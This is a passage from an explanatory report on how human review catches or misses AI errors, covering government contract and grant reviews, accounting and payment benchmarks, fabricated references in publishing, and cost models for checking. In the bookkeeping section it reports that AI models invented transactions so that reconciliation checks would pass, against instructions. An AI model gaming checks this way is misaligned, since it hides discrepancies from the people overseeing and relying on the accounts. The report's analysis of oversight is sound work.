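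The script sent each contract to an older OpenAI model twice. The first request extracted details such as the contract number and total value. The second asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. Both requests included only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. The prompt told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but it did not explain how the VA works or which services the law requires. The prompt also asked whether VA staff could do the work themselves and whether the price was reasonable, which the opening pages of a contract rarely show.

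The model assigned a value of $34 million to each of about 1,100 contracts, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were in a public database, so checking them would have taken little effort. Even without the database, counting repeated values would have shown that something was wrong, because 1,100 contracts at $34 million each add up to about $37 billion.

Other mistakes came from the question the model was given. It flagged internet service for VA offices because the service was several steps removed from patient care. It also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had marked every field "not found" and treated the contract as administrative support. A simple check could have blocked any decision on a contract with no extracted details.

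The prompt also contained corrections from earlier trials. ProPublica found that all dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, and none with contracts it had flagged wrongly. Repeated testing therefore made the script more likely to flag contracts, but not necessarily more accurate.

This was close to single-shot use, because nothing checked the first answer before the second request or the second answer before it went on the list. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, but it is less clear what happened to the list afterwards. Lavingia told ProPublica that he passed it to VA employees with the "munchable" contracts at the top, that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review", and that staff later corrected the wrong values. He also said he would never recommend that someone run his code and follow its output. The VA described multiple reviews by its contracting experts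 and senior staff.

ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. That does not prove that the script caused the cancellations or that the reviewers were careless. But VA employees said they had sometimes had only hours to defend a contract in DOGE's earlier reviews, and an internal email limited each defence to 255 characters. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the VA's refusal to answer questions left no basis for confidence in its review. The VA could settle much of this uncertainty by publishing how many flagged contracts its reviewers kept, and why.

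### Grants cancelled after a yes-or-no question

Court records give a fuller account of another DOGE review. In April 2025, more than 1,400 recipients of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, received notices cancelling their grants, which were worth over $100 million in total. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), the federal judge's ruling in the case, describes how DOGE chose which grants to cancel.

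NEH staff first rated grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects the new administration opposed. Justin Fox of DOGE then looked for further grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with yes or no and be shorter than 120 characters. Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions this way, according to the list of exhibits from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs.

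Fox did not define DEI for the model, and he and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh did not read the applications. McMahon points out that the words "relate at all" let in almost anything that mentioned history, culture or identity. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to digitise books with movable flaps, on the grounds that the digitisation project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

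A human reviewer, NEH acting chairman Michael McDonald, did object. He did not know that the reasons came from ChatGPT, but he could see that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that grants with no DEI component should continue, but acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE sent the notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Unlike a nominal reviewer, McDonald had examined at least some of the reasons, but he had no power to refuse, and his name made the result look like an ordinary agency decision.

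On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated constitutional protections for free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. A more accurate model would not have made the cancellations lawful, since DOGE would still have lacked the authority.

The case also shows that an audit trail needs to record how AI was used. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered it to search again, it produced about 3,700 more, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. A grantee who had seen only the cancellation letter could not have challenged the model's reasoning, because the letter gave entirely different reasons.

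### A year of one company's books

Bookkeeping tests a workflow differently because each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances. In the 2025 test AccountingBench, the research company Penrose gave leading models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books each month, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a certified accountant.

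Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of the accountant's after the first month, but were later off by more than 15 per cent, or about half a million dollars. A steady error of 1 per cent a month would compound to less than 13 per cent over a year, so the error accelerated.

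The models began with ordinary mistakes, putting some transactions in the wrong category or recording them before understanding the source data. They then had trouble correcting the entries and eventually stopped trying, which led to further errors.

The books nevertheless kept passing their reconciliation checks. Readers on frontpage, a technology news and discussion site, quote Penrose's explanation that models could make the numbers add up by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones, even though Penrose had explicitly told them not to. Bookkeepers call this a "plug", an entry that exists only to make two totals agree. It passes the check by hiding the discrepancy. An accountant who sees a $4,000 gap knows that something is missing, but an invented $4,000 expense removes that warning and leaves the books with a false expense as well as the original error.

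A reconciliation that compares only totals can't detect a plug, an entry made up to force the totals to agree. A stricter check would require every entry to cite a bank transaction or a document, and software would confirm that the document exists and that no other entry has used it. If a model can proceed only when the totals agree, the workflow should also let it stop, report that it failed, and leave the gap for a person to resolve.

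AccountingBench tested models from 2025, and people working with AI seem to do much better than those models did alone. Public Accountant cites a study by researchers at Stanford and MIT in which accountants with AI tools closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept more detailed ledgers, with no loss of quality.

### Better accountants, or more careful buyers?

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of 160 tasks, written by accounting experts and set in ten invented companies at the end of a month. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4 per cent of the grading criteria on average. One model completed 21.5 per cent of tasks perfectly in at least one of eight attempts, but no model completed more than 2.6 per cent perfectly in all eight. The tasks were harder than ordinary bookkeeping because the researchers chose ones on which earlier models had scored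 poorly. They also left out tasks that required asking someone for clarification, as real accountants often do.

Scores have since risen. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the test's current leaderboard, lists a top score of 71.5 per cent of criteria met, though on a revised set of 100 tasks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes two money-related tests, on which the best agents pass 42.5 per cent of attempts at finance work and 10.8 per cent at tax work. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95 per cent of the criteria.

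The best models in Benchek's study usually found the right documents and then misapplied them. In one task, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. The amount was correct, so checking that the $15,000 was in the accounts would not have caught the lack of valid permission.

In another task, set in a law firm, reconciliation missed an error. The firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense, when it should have recorded them as costs advanced for a client. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the list of client advances with the matching ledger account. Both showed zero because both omitted the fees, and the model concluded from the match that the ledger needed no correction. It had not opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees.

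Benchek and colleagues also tried a more elaborate setup, in which models could delegate work to other agents and software blocked repeated or invalid actions. Scores rose by an average of only 1.2 percentage points, and the two leading models did slightly worse. The added controls dealt with faulty actions, but none of the failures the researchers analysed in the three best models involved tool use. None of the additions independently reviewed the accounting, so the result is little evidence of how a workflow with such a review would perform.

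Payments have clearer rules, and the best agents now follow them well. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets in a digital currency tied to the dollar and 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. The other models were less reliable. Paying twice or paying more than the seller's list price accounted for 63 per cent of all failed runs. When sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents did so in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

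Sonnet 5.5 also leads Surge AI's tax test, so skill with accounts evidently does not guarantee care with payments. It passed every benchmark task that was mainly about staying within a budget, but only 27 per cent of those with dishonest sellers. A company that tested it only with honest suppliers would have thought it safe. Ordinary software can prevent both common errors by checking each request against past receipts and the price list before releasing the money.

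Some dishonest charges are harder to detect because the seller is who it claims to be and delivers what it promised. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tests 20 kinds of fraud, including six of this type. Its detector flagged 6.5 per cent of honest payments and did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds. A person could review the flagged payments, but each review cost about $1, which was 143 times the median payment of $0.007. Ten thousand honest payments of that size would total $70, and reviewing the false alarms would cost about $650. When payments are this small, a person can sensibly approve a budget or a seller, but not each payment.

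### What supervisors expect

Financial supervisors have so far left firms to decide where a person should approve an agent's work. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists risks of AI agents in its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, published in December 2025. These include agents acting without human validation and approval, exceeding the authority their user intended, and taking chains of steps too complicated to trace afterwards. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their actions.

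The Monetary Authority of Singapore took a similar approach in its November 2025 consultation paper on AI risk management. Under its proposed guidelines, which cover AI agents, financial institutions should match their controls, including human oversight, to the risk of each use. Neither document sets an amount above which a person must approve a payment, or a share of errors that the reviewer must catch.

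### Ten thousand invoices and a limit

Many companies have a person review only the payments above a set amount. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, of which 9,500 are small, averaging $1,000, and 500 are for $10,000 or more, averaging $20,000. If 2% of each group are wrong and overcharge by an average of 10%, there are 190 small errors of about $100 each and 10 large ones of about $2,000 each.

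Each invoice goes through up to three checks:

- A matching rule finds 70 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct invoices.
- An AI check reads the invoices that matched. It finds a third of the remaining errors, which are the harder ones, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of correct invoices.
- A person reads every remaining invoice of $10,000 or more, finds half of the errors still there, and raises no false alarms.

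Staff investigate everything the software flags and always reach the right answer, which is generous.

| Stage | Small errors left | Large errors left | Money at risk | False alarms at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 190 | 10 | $39,000 | – |
| After the matching rule | 57 | 3 | $11,700 | 196 |
| After the AI check | 38 | 2 | $7,800 | 96 |
| After the person | 38 | 1 | $5,800 | 0 |

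The checks save 85 per cent of the money at risk. To do this, staff investigate 452 flags, 292 of which are false alarms, and the person reads about 477 large invoices to find one error. Of the 39 errors missed, 38 are on invoices below the limit. Small invoices' share of the money at risk rises from just under half at the start to about two-thirds at the end, because the last check doesn't cover them.

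So far the small errors are separate accidents, and losing $3,800 to them may be acceptable. A repeated error is more dangerous. Suppose the matching rule ignores differences of less than $100 so that staff don't have to investigate every delivery charge. A supplier adds $90 to each of 300 small invoices. All 300 pass the rule, and an AI check that reads one invoice at a time may not flag such a modest fee. The company loses $27,000, more than four times what it lost to all the other escaped errors. A person would have reviewed a single overcharge of $27,000. A model that misread one supplier's invoice layout could cause the same loss without anyone being dishonest.

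Lowering the limit would make the person read thousands more invoices, and they might still approve a $90 fee. It would take less work to have software add up the ignored differences for each supplier and send the total to a person when it passes, say, $1,000. The overcharging supplier would reach that total on its twelfth invoice. A separate running total of payments to each supplier would reveal when a buyer splits a $15,000 purchase into two invoices of $7,500 to stay under the limit.

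## What happens when the output is published?

An error in print can stay there for years, because readers assume that an author, an editor and perhaps an outside reviewer have already checked the text. Publishing is a review workflow much older than AI, and invented references are the best measure of how well it handles AI errors. A cited work either exists or doesn't, so researchers can count invented references without judging anybody's argument.

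### Checking 97 million references

In May 2026 the medical journal *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues. They examined papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, that were published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) puts the total at 2,471,758 papers with 125.6 million references. The team kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to a single record in the main index of medical research.

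According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the system looked up each identifier and compared the record with the details in the citing paper. Filters then removed likely false alarms, and the system searched for the remaining titles in four databases, including Google Scholar. It counted a title as fabricated if it was in none of them. If the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else, it counted as an ordinary reference error.

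This was itself a review workflow in which a language model screened the results and independent people checked them, as Topaz explained to Lin (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz called false alarms the hardest technical problem. Only about one reference in 24,000 turned out to be fabricated, so a system that wrongly flagged one real reference in 10,000 would have raised about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fakes. The finished system had a precision of 91 per cent, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged as fabricated are probably real.

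| | 2023 | 2025 | First seven weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | 4 | 51.3 (end of year) | 56.9 |
| Papers with at least one | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |

Some news reports mixed up the two rows. The 56.9 figure counts fabricated references, and some papers contain several, so the share of papers affected in early 2026 was about 36 in 10,000. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 had one or two fabricated references. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers, and about 45 had been corrected or retracted. Many of the papers were less than a year old at the time, so the share with no action should fall a little.

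In their audit, Topaz and colleagues could not determine who or what had invented the references. The timing is consistent with chatbot use, because the rise became steep in mid-2024, when papers written with chatbots would have started to appear. But they also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent papers. In one surgical journal, the same two people were the core authors on 11 papers that together contained 15 fabricated references.

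### A second audit with a much higher count

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers posted before journal review). Some real references never match a database because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so Zhao and colleagues measured the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT and treated only the later excess as invented. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

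The estimated rate for PubMed Central in August 2025 was 0.27 per cent of references. At about 51 references a paper, that is nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of the same year.

The most likely reason for the gap is that the *Lancet* team checked only references with a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so most invented references were probably among the 23 per cent that the team excluded. Practical Neurology lists that exclusion among the audit's limitations, and adds that the team estimated the audit's precision but not the share of all fakes it found. Zhao's method could overcount, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would count as invention. The true figure may lie between the two, but the *Lancet* number is almost certainly far too low.

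### Who was supposed to look it up?

In September 2025, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a commentary by two Israeli scientists on immune tissue around the ageing brain. *谁的锅？* (Li and Mei, 2026) recounts the journal's explanation for retracting it. The scientists had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references. Copilot returned about a dozen, most of which did not exist, and the scientists submitted the commentary without checking them.

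Turning an identifier into a reference requires looking up the record, as ordinary reference software does. Copilot instead wrote text that resembled the result of a lookup. The scientists may have thought of the task as clerical, like alphabetizing a list, and left it to Copilot. The journal evidently relied on them to get the references right. Typing a few of the numbers into PubMed would have exposed the problem within a minute.

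A consultancy report also involves a paying client. In 2025 Deloitte reviewed part of Australia's welfare system for the employment department, for a fee of about A$440,000. The department published the report in July, presumably assuming that Deloitte's consultants had read the sources they cited. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of by a colleague he knew. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and refunded part of its fee.

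A KPMG report on AI had a failure similar to Deloitte's, according to Hale (2026) in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*. An Australian government-commissioned report on research integrity also contained a fake reference, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*.

AI errors can reach print when everyone leaves the checking to someone else. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer had compiled the list with AI and not checked it. King Features, which supplies ready-made pages to newspapers, distributed it in a supplement, and the *Sun-Times* printed the supplement without anyone in the newsroom reading it. The paper's owner later said it had wrongly assumed that King Features had its own editorial process. Readers found the error when they looked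 for the books.

Some outlets appear to publish without any human involvement. Techdirt reported that over two months in 2026, a site called News-USA Today quoted at least five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. One phone call to the group would have exposed any of them.

### One signature on a brief

The best-documented court case is still *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury claim against an airline in New York. In 2023 a lawyer named Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it supplied several court decisions that did not exist. When Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar and relied on Schwartz for the research. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases. The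 judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

LoDuca's signature was meant to certify that somebody had made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Schwartz did make an inquiry, but he asked ChatGPT, which had produced the error. Scientists have done the same. Retraction Watch quotes an author who asked ChatGPT to check his references for mistakes and still published a fake one.

Large firms with more layers of review also make this mistake. In April 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell acknowledged that AI had invented material in one of its court filings. In June, Techdirt reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had been caught citing fake cases and then filed a correction that contained more of them. The citations in a correction need to be looked up just like those in the original, but a lawyer rushing to fix an embarrassing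 error may skip that step again.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, puts the number of court cases with sanctions for such errors at over 2,000 as of October. This rough total covers only the cases in which somebody noticed the error. Courts probably catch more of these errors than journals do, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for them. The airline's lawyers, for example, stood to win if the cases were fake. A peer reviewer gains nothing by finding a fake reference and is usually not paid for looking.

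### Why experienced reviewers let them through

Peer reviewers mainly judge whether a study's methods and argument are sound, and editors judge whether the paper is clear and suits the journal. Both can do this well without opening the cited sources. CIDRAP cites earlier reviews of medical journals in which about a quarter of references contained an error. Topaz and colleagues take this as proof that peer review does not normally include checking references, although Topaz told ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking.

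The fake references are also convincing. In a 2025 cancer-journal paper about a surgical technique, 18 of 30 references were made up. Each fit the paper's narrow subject, listed real urologists as authors, and was dated 2023 or 2024. A specialist might well think they had missed a recent article. Automation bias may add to the problem, but the fakes would be hard to spot even for a reader who didn't know AI was involved.

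Zhao and colleagues found that existing checks remove few invented references. In August 2025, such references were 4.5 times as common in manuscripts rejected by moderators at arXiv, a large preprint site, as in those they accepted, but 78.8 per cent of the invented references still passed moderation. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained after journal review. These figures come from different sites, but if both rates applied to one manuscript, about two-thirds of its invented references would survive. Some authors probably removed fakes themselves while revising, in which case the journals caught fewer than the figures suggest.

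A journal that relies on spot checks will usually miss this kind of error, because most affected papers have only a few fake references among many real ones. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented and a reviewer opens five at random, the chance of finding it is 10 per cent. Spot checks work better in the worst cases, such as the surgical paper with 18 fakes out of 30, where five random lookups would almost certainly have found one.

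References need to be checked in the version that will be published, because an AI tool can add a fake one after the author has checked them all. Topaz began the audit after a journal editor caught a fake reference in his own commentary. He had verified the references, but the chatbot he used to polish the text added a fake one during revisions. Atallah, a psychologist, told Retraction Watch that she kept her real sources in a reference manager, but invented ones appeared each time she refined the draft with tools that included AI. She said she deleted some, kept others to verify later, and then submitted the wrong version of the file. The foundation's workflow has the same gap, because its source check runs before the model drafts the reasons.

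Zhao and colleagues found that invented references become much rarer as the number of authors grows. Extra readers seem to help, but some of the drop may reflect experience, because authors who cite invented works also tend to have published much less than their peers.

### Nine months to retract, and a copy in the database

| Work | Published | Withdrawn or corrected | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
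| Three of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | October 2026 | October 2026 | Under a day |
| Paper on fertility in Hong Kong | October 2025 | December 2025 | About two months |
| Deloitte's report | July 2025 | October 2025 | About three months |
| Paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* | September 2025 | May 2026 | About eight months |
| PNAS commentary | September 2025 | July 2026 | Just over nine months |

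The first row shows how quickly a publisher can make a correction when it controls the files and expert readers are paying attention. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI put 722 AI-generated manuscripts online on 6 October and took down three with errors within 24 hours. The errors were not fake references. A journal, by contrast, has to contact the authors, hear their side and often wait for a university to investigate.

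All of these cases are quick by the standards of science. Retraction now takes about three years, according to Blizovsky (2026) on the Israeli science site Hayadan. In November, a panel of the US National Academies recommended that journals resolve complaints within 25 weeks and stop treating retraction as a punishment. The Academies delayed publication of the panel's report after reporters at *Science* found sources in it that looked fabricated. By the end of the month, the Academies had released it again with corrections, according to a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

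Even 25 weeks is a long time given how fast new invented references appear. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for August 2025, PubMed Central would gain about 47,000 more in that time and about 290,000 in three years.

Fake references that have already been published can spread. Google Scholar builds its index partly from the reference lists of other papers, so a work that never existed can get an entry. This happened before language models too. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) discusses one such work with 43 citations. Zhao and colleagues found that entries of this kind have multiplied since 2024. An author who looks up a fake reference may now find it listed and conclude that it is real. Audits can make the same mistake. Zhao's own system accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so it may have counted the most cited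 fakes as genuine.

Some of the fake citations have already appeared in other articles and in systematic reviews that guide patient care, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. Retracting the first paper does not remove them from these later publications.

Scholars rarely learn that they have been cited for works that don't exist. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an exception, in which the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article and wrote to all six people it had falsely cited. One of them, the Harvard historian Sarah Richardson, suspects that most such citations are never discovered.

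### What stops a fake before print?

The easiest remedy is to have software look up every reference when a manuscript arrives, before an editor or reviewer reads it. Topaz and colleagues recommend this, and some leading journals already do it. Li and Mei report that a spokesperson for the *Science* journals said the journals use automated tools and had not found a fabricated reference in any paper they had published. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also have tools for verifying references, while the publisher PLOS was still looking for a suitable one.

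*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares several detection tools and finds that they use different methods and vary in how well they work. People still have to check the results. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education research, reviewers started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented, which is about 15 lookups for each confirmed fake. However, they were deliberately cautious about what they confirmed.

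A journal could ask authors to do most of those lookups. If the software can't find a reference, the journal can ask them for a copy of the work before review begins. Authors who have read an obscure source can usually supply it quickly, and those who can't will learn that the reference needs checking.

Software that checks only titles will miss some fake citations. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) sorts fakes into three levels of difficulty. At the first level, the cited work does not exist. At the second, the citation mixes real and false details. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example in which the title and conference were genuine but every author was wrong. Comparing all the details would catch this fake, which a title search would miss. At the third level, a checker often needs the full text of the source. Neither large audit set out to count fakes at the second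 or third level.

Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that authors are responsible for the whole paper, including its references, and that a journal should retract any paper with an invented reference. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes their hope that retractions would make other authors more careful. Topaz's team asks for a correction or retraction only when the fakes undermine a paper's conclusions.

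The milder rule seems fairer to a sound experiment with one bad reference in its introduction. But an invented reference is also evidence that nobody read that source, so there is good reason to check all the others before deciding. Invented references undermine a review article more than an experiment, because the review's conclusions depend entirely on other people's work. Review articles also had a 57 per cent higher rate of fabrication in the *Lancet* audit.

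Authors were already responsible for their references in every case described here, but that did not prevent the errors. In the Hong Kong case, the first author was a doctoral student, and the corresponding author, a professor, later gave up an associate deanship. A more specific rule would require a record, for each claim, of who opened the source and which passage supports it. Completing that record for the PNAS commentary would have shown either author that the sources were missing.

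US federal courts have long required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing. Since 2023, some judges have also required them to certify that a person has checked any text written by AI. The Associated Press tells its journalists to treat AI output as unvetted source material. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that arXiv has begun to impose sanctions for AI errors.

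Such rules make it easier to punish an offender. There is less reason to think they prevent the offence, since the duty LoDuca breached in 2023 was already decades old and thousands of lawyers have ignored similar duties since. As with any nominal review, a lawyer can easily sign a certificate without checking the citations. A court could instead require a working link to every decision a brief cites, so that its clerks could look them up in minutes.

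### Are invented references disappearing?

Current models invent far fewer references than ChatGPT did in 2023. That year, researchers asked it for short literature reviews and found that 55 per cent of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to newer models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, although some other models still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the leading models' rate of invented references is at or near zero. In late November, Retraction Watch reported in a headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past".

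Published papers do not show the improvement yet. The *Lancet* audit was still finding more fakes in February 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that confirmed fakes at SIGCSE, a large conference on computing education, rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

Both findings can be true. Topaz and colleagues put the usual time from submission to publication at 100 to 200 days, and authors may have written their drafts months before that, so papers from early 2026 largely reflect the models of 2025. Many people also use older or cheaper models than the ones that did best in Queen and Zou's test. The test also covered only one kind of request. The PNAS authors wanted a list reformatted, and a model that searches carefully when asked for a literature review might not do so when the task looks clerical. If the improvement extends to ordinary use, the number of fakes in print should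 start to fall during 2027. An audit of papers from the second half of 2026 would give the first real indication.

### The source exists but doesn't say so

A model that no longer invents sources can still misuse real ones. In *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, Polygnotus (2026) collected examples of the crudest kind from Wikipedia articles with AI-written text. A list of Chicago's tallest buildings cited a paper on photosynthesis, and an article about a fish cited a 1975 paper about a sedative and sexual disorders. The model had learned that good articles contain PubMed identifiers, so it supplied numbers, and nearly any plausible number belongs to a real paper. Software that tests only whether a link works would pass these citations, but a reader who clicked would see the mistake at once.

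It is much harder to notice when a real paper on the right subject does not support the sentence citing it. The study may have been done in mice when the sentence is about people, or it may have found an association when the sentence claims a cause. A lookup can confirm that a source exists, but somebody has to read the source and understand the claim to catch this error. Zhao and colleagues think such errors are more common than invented references and that reliable ways of detecting them are still being developed. They also point out that a policy memo or news story often has no reference list for software to check.

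As invented references become rarer, reviewers will lose a useful warning sign. An editor who finds one fake title can infer that the author probably did not read the sources. When all the references exist, the editor has no such warning, even if a model chose them and nobody opened them.

The foundation's published refusal of the rural clinic is an error of this kind. Any reference checker would accept its citation of the accounts, and so would a reporter who opened them to confirm the $310,000 but did not read the footnote.

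## When is a review step worth its cost?

Somebody at the foundation has to read the actual accounts to catch the footnote about the rural clinic's reserves. If that takes ten minutes per application, checking all nine hundred takes 150 hours a year. Whether that time is well spent depends on how often the AI is wrong, how quickly a reader can find an error, and how much harm an undetected error does.

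### Minutes of checking against hours of trouble

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, combines these considerations in a small mathematical model with four quantities, three of them times in minutes:

- *q*, the share of drafts that contain an error
- *κ* (kappa), the average time a checker needs to find an error that is there
- *R*, the time it takes to repair an error once the checker has found it
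- *c*, the time that an escaped error costs later, whoever has to deal with it

Lijo treats checking as a search and borrows a formula from a 1946 US Navy report. The chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)

If *κ* is 5 minutes, a five-minute check finds 63 per cent of errors, and a ten-minute check finds 86 per cent. At the start, each minute of checking finds an error in about *q*/*κ* of drafts, and each error found saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking therefore pays only if

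*q* > *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 10 minutes to repair if the checker finds it and 600 minutes to sort out if it escapes. The threshold is 5 / 590, or 0.85 per cent. By this reckoning, nobody should check an AI that is wrong less often than that. Above the threshold, the best checking time is

*κ* × ln(*q* / threshold)

For an AI that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, this gives about 12 minutes. A check reduces the average time lost per draft from 60 minutes of later trouble to about 18 minutes, including checking, repairs and escaped errors.

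The threshold depends heavily on the stakes, as the table shows for the same *κ* and *R*.

| Cost of an escaped error | Threshold | Best checking time if 10% of drafts are wrong | Clean audits needed before checking can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | none | 29 |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 12 minutes | 352 |
| 100 hours | 0.08% | 24 minutes | about 3,600 |

The last column is there because nobody knows an AI's true error rate in advance. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.85 per cent, an organisation must audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. The foundation would need almost five months of applications to reach that number. A single error would raise the number of drafts required to about 560.

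Audits can also be wrong. If the foundation's auditors miss half of all errors, 352 clean audits show only that the true error rate is below about 1.7 per cent. Answer keys can contain errors too. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI models on financial documents and found one wrong answer in the key. Two models had lost marks for correct answers, and a third had looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key.

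### Faster without being cleaner

In Lijo's model, if the AI improves but its error rate stays above the threshold, a checker who knows the new rate will spend less time on each draft and let through just as many errors as before.

| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share still wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
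| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

The checker stops when another minute of checking would find too few errors to justify the time. That happens when 0.85 per cent of drafts still contain an error, however many were wrong at first. A more accurate AI gets the checker to that point sooner, but the finished work contains fewer errors only if the AI's own error rate is below 0.85 per cent.

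Making errors easier to find improves speed and quality. If the foundation linked every figure to its page in the application and this cut *κ* from five minutes to one, the best checking time at a 10 per cent error rate would fall to about 4 minutes, and only 0.17 per cent of drafts would go out with errors. Lijo did not test this prediction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments that support it, in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious.

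The constant 0.85 per cent rests on the assumptions that each draft contains at most one error that matters, repairs introduce no new errors, and the checker decides in advance how long to look. If the checker instead stops at the first error, the share that escapes rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60 per cent when 30 per cent of drafts are wrong to 0.84 per cent when 2 per cent are. The share also changes with the AI's error rate under a different formula for how quickly errors turn up.

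The least realistic assumption is that checkers treat the consequences of a missed error as their own. Cigna's doctors did not pay the bills of the patients whose claims they denied. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker whose interests differ from the employer's. In the model, a tiny difference in how well two workers detect errors can lead one to check carefully and the other to check nothing. A better AI can also lower the quality of some workers' output, because it becomes rational for them to delegate more and check less. These results are theoretical, but they require only that workers bear the effort of checking and few of the consequences of mistakes, not that they are lazy or biased.

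Lijo's model also does not account for checkers that introduce errors into correct work, as Jev did with GPT-6.1 Sol's spreadsheets. With such a checker, skipping the review may be better even when the AI's error rate is above the threshold.

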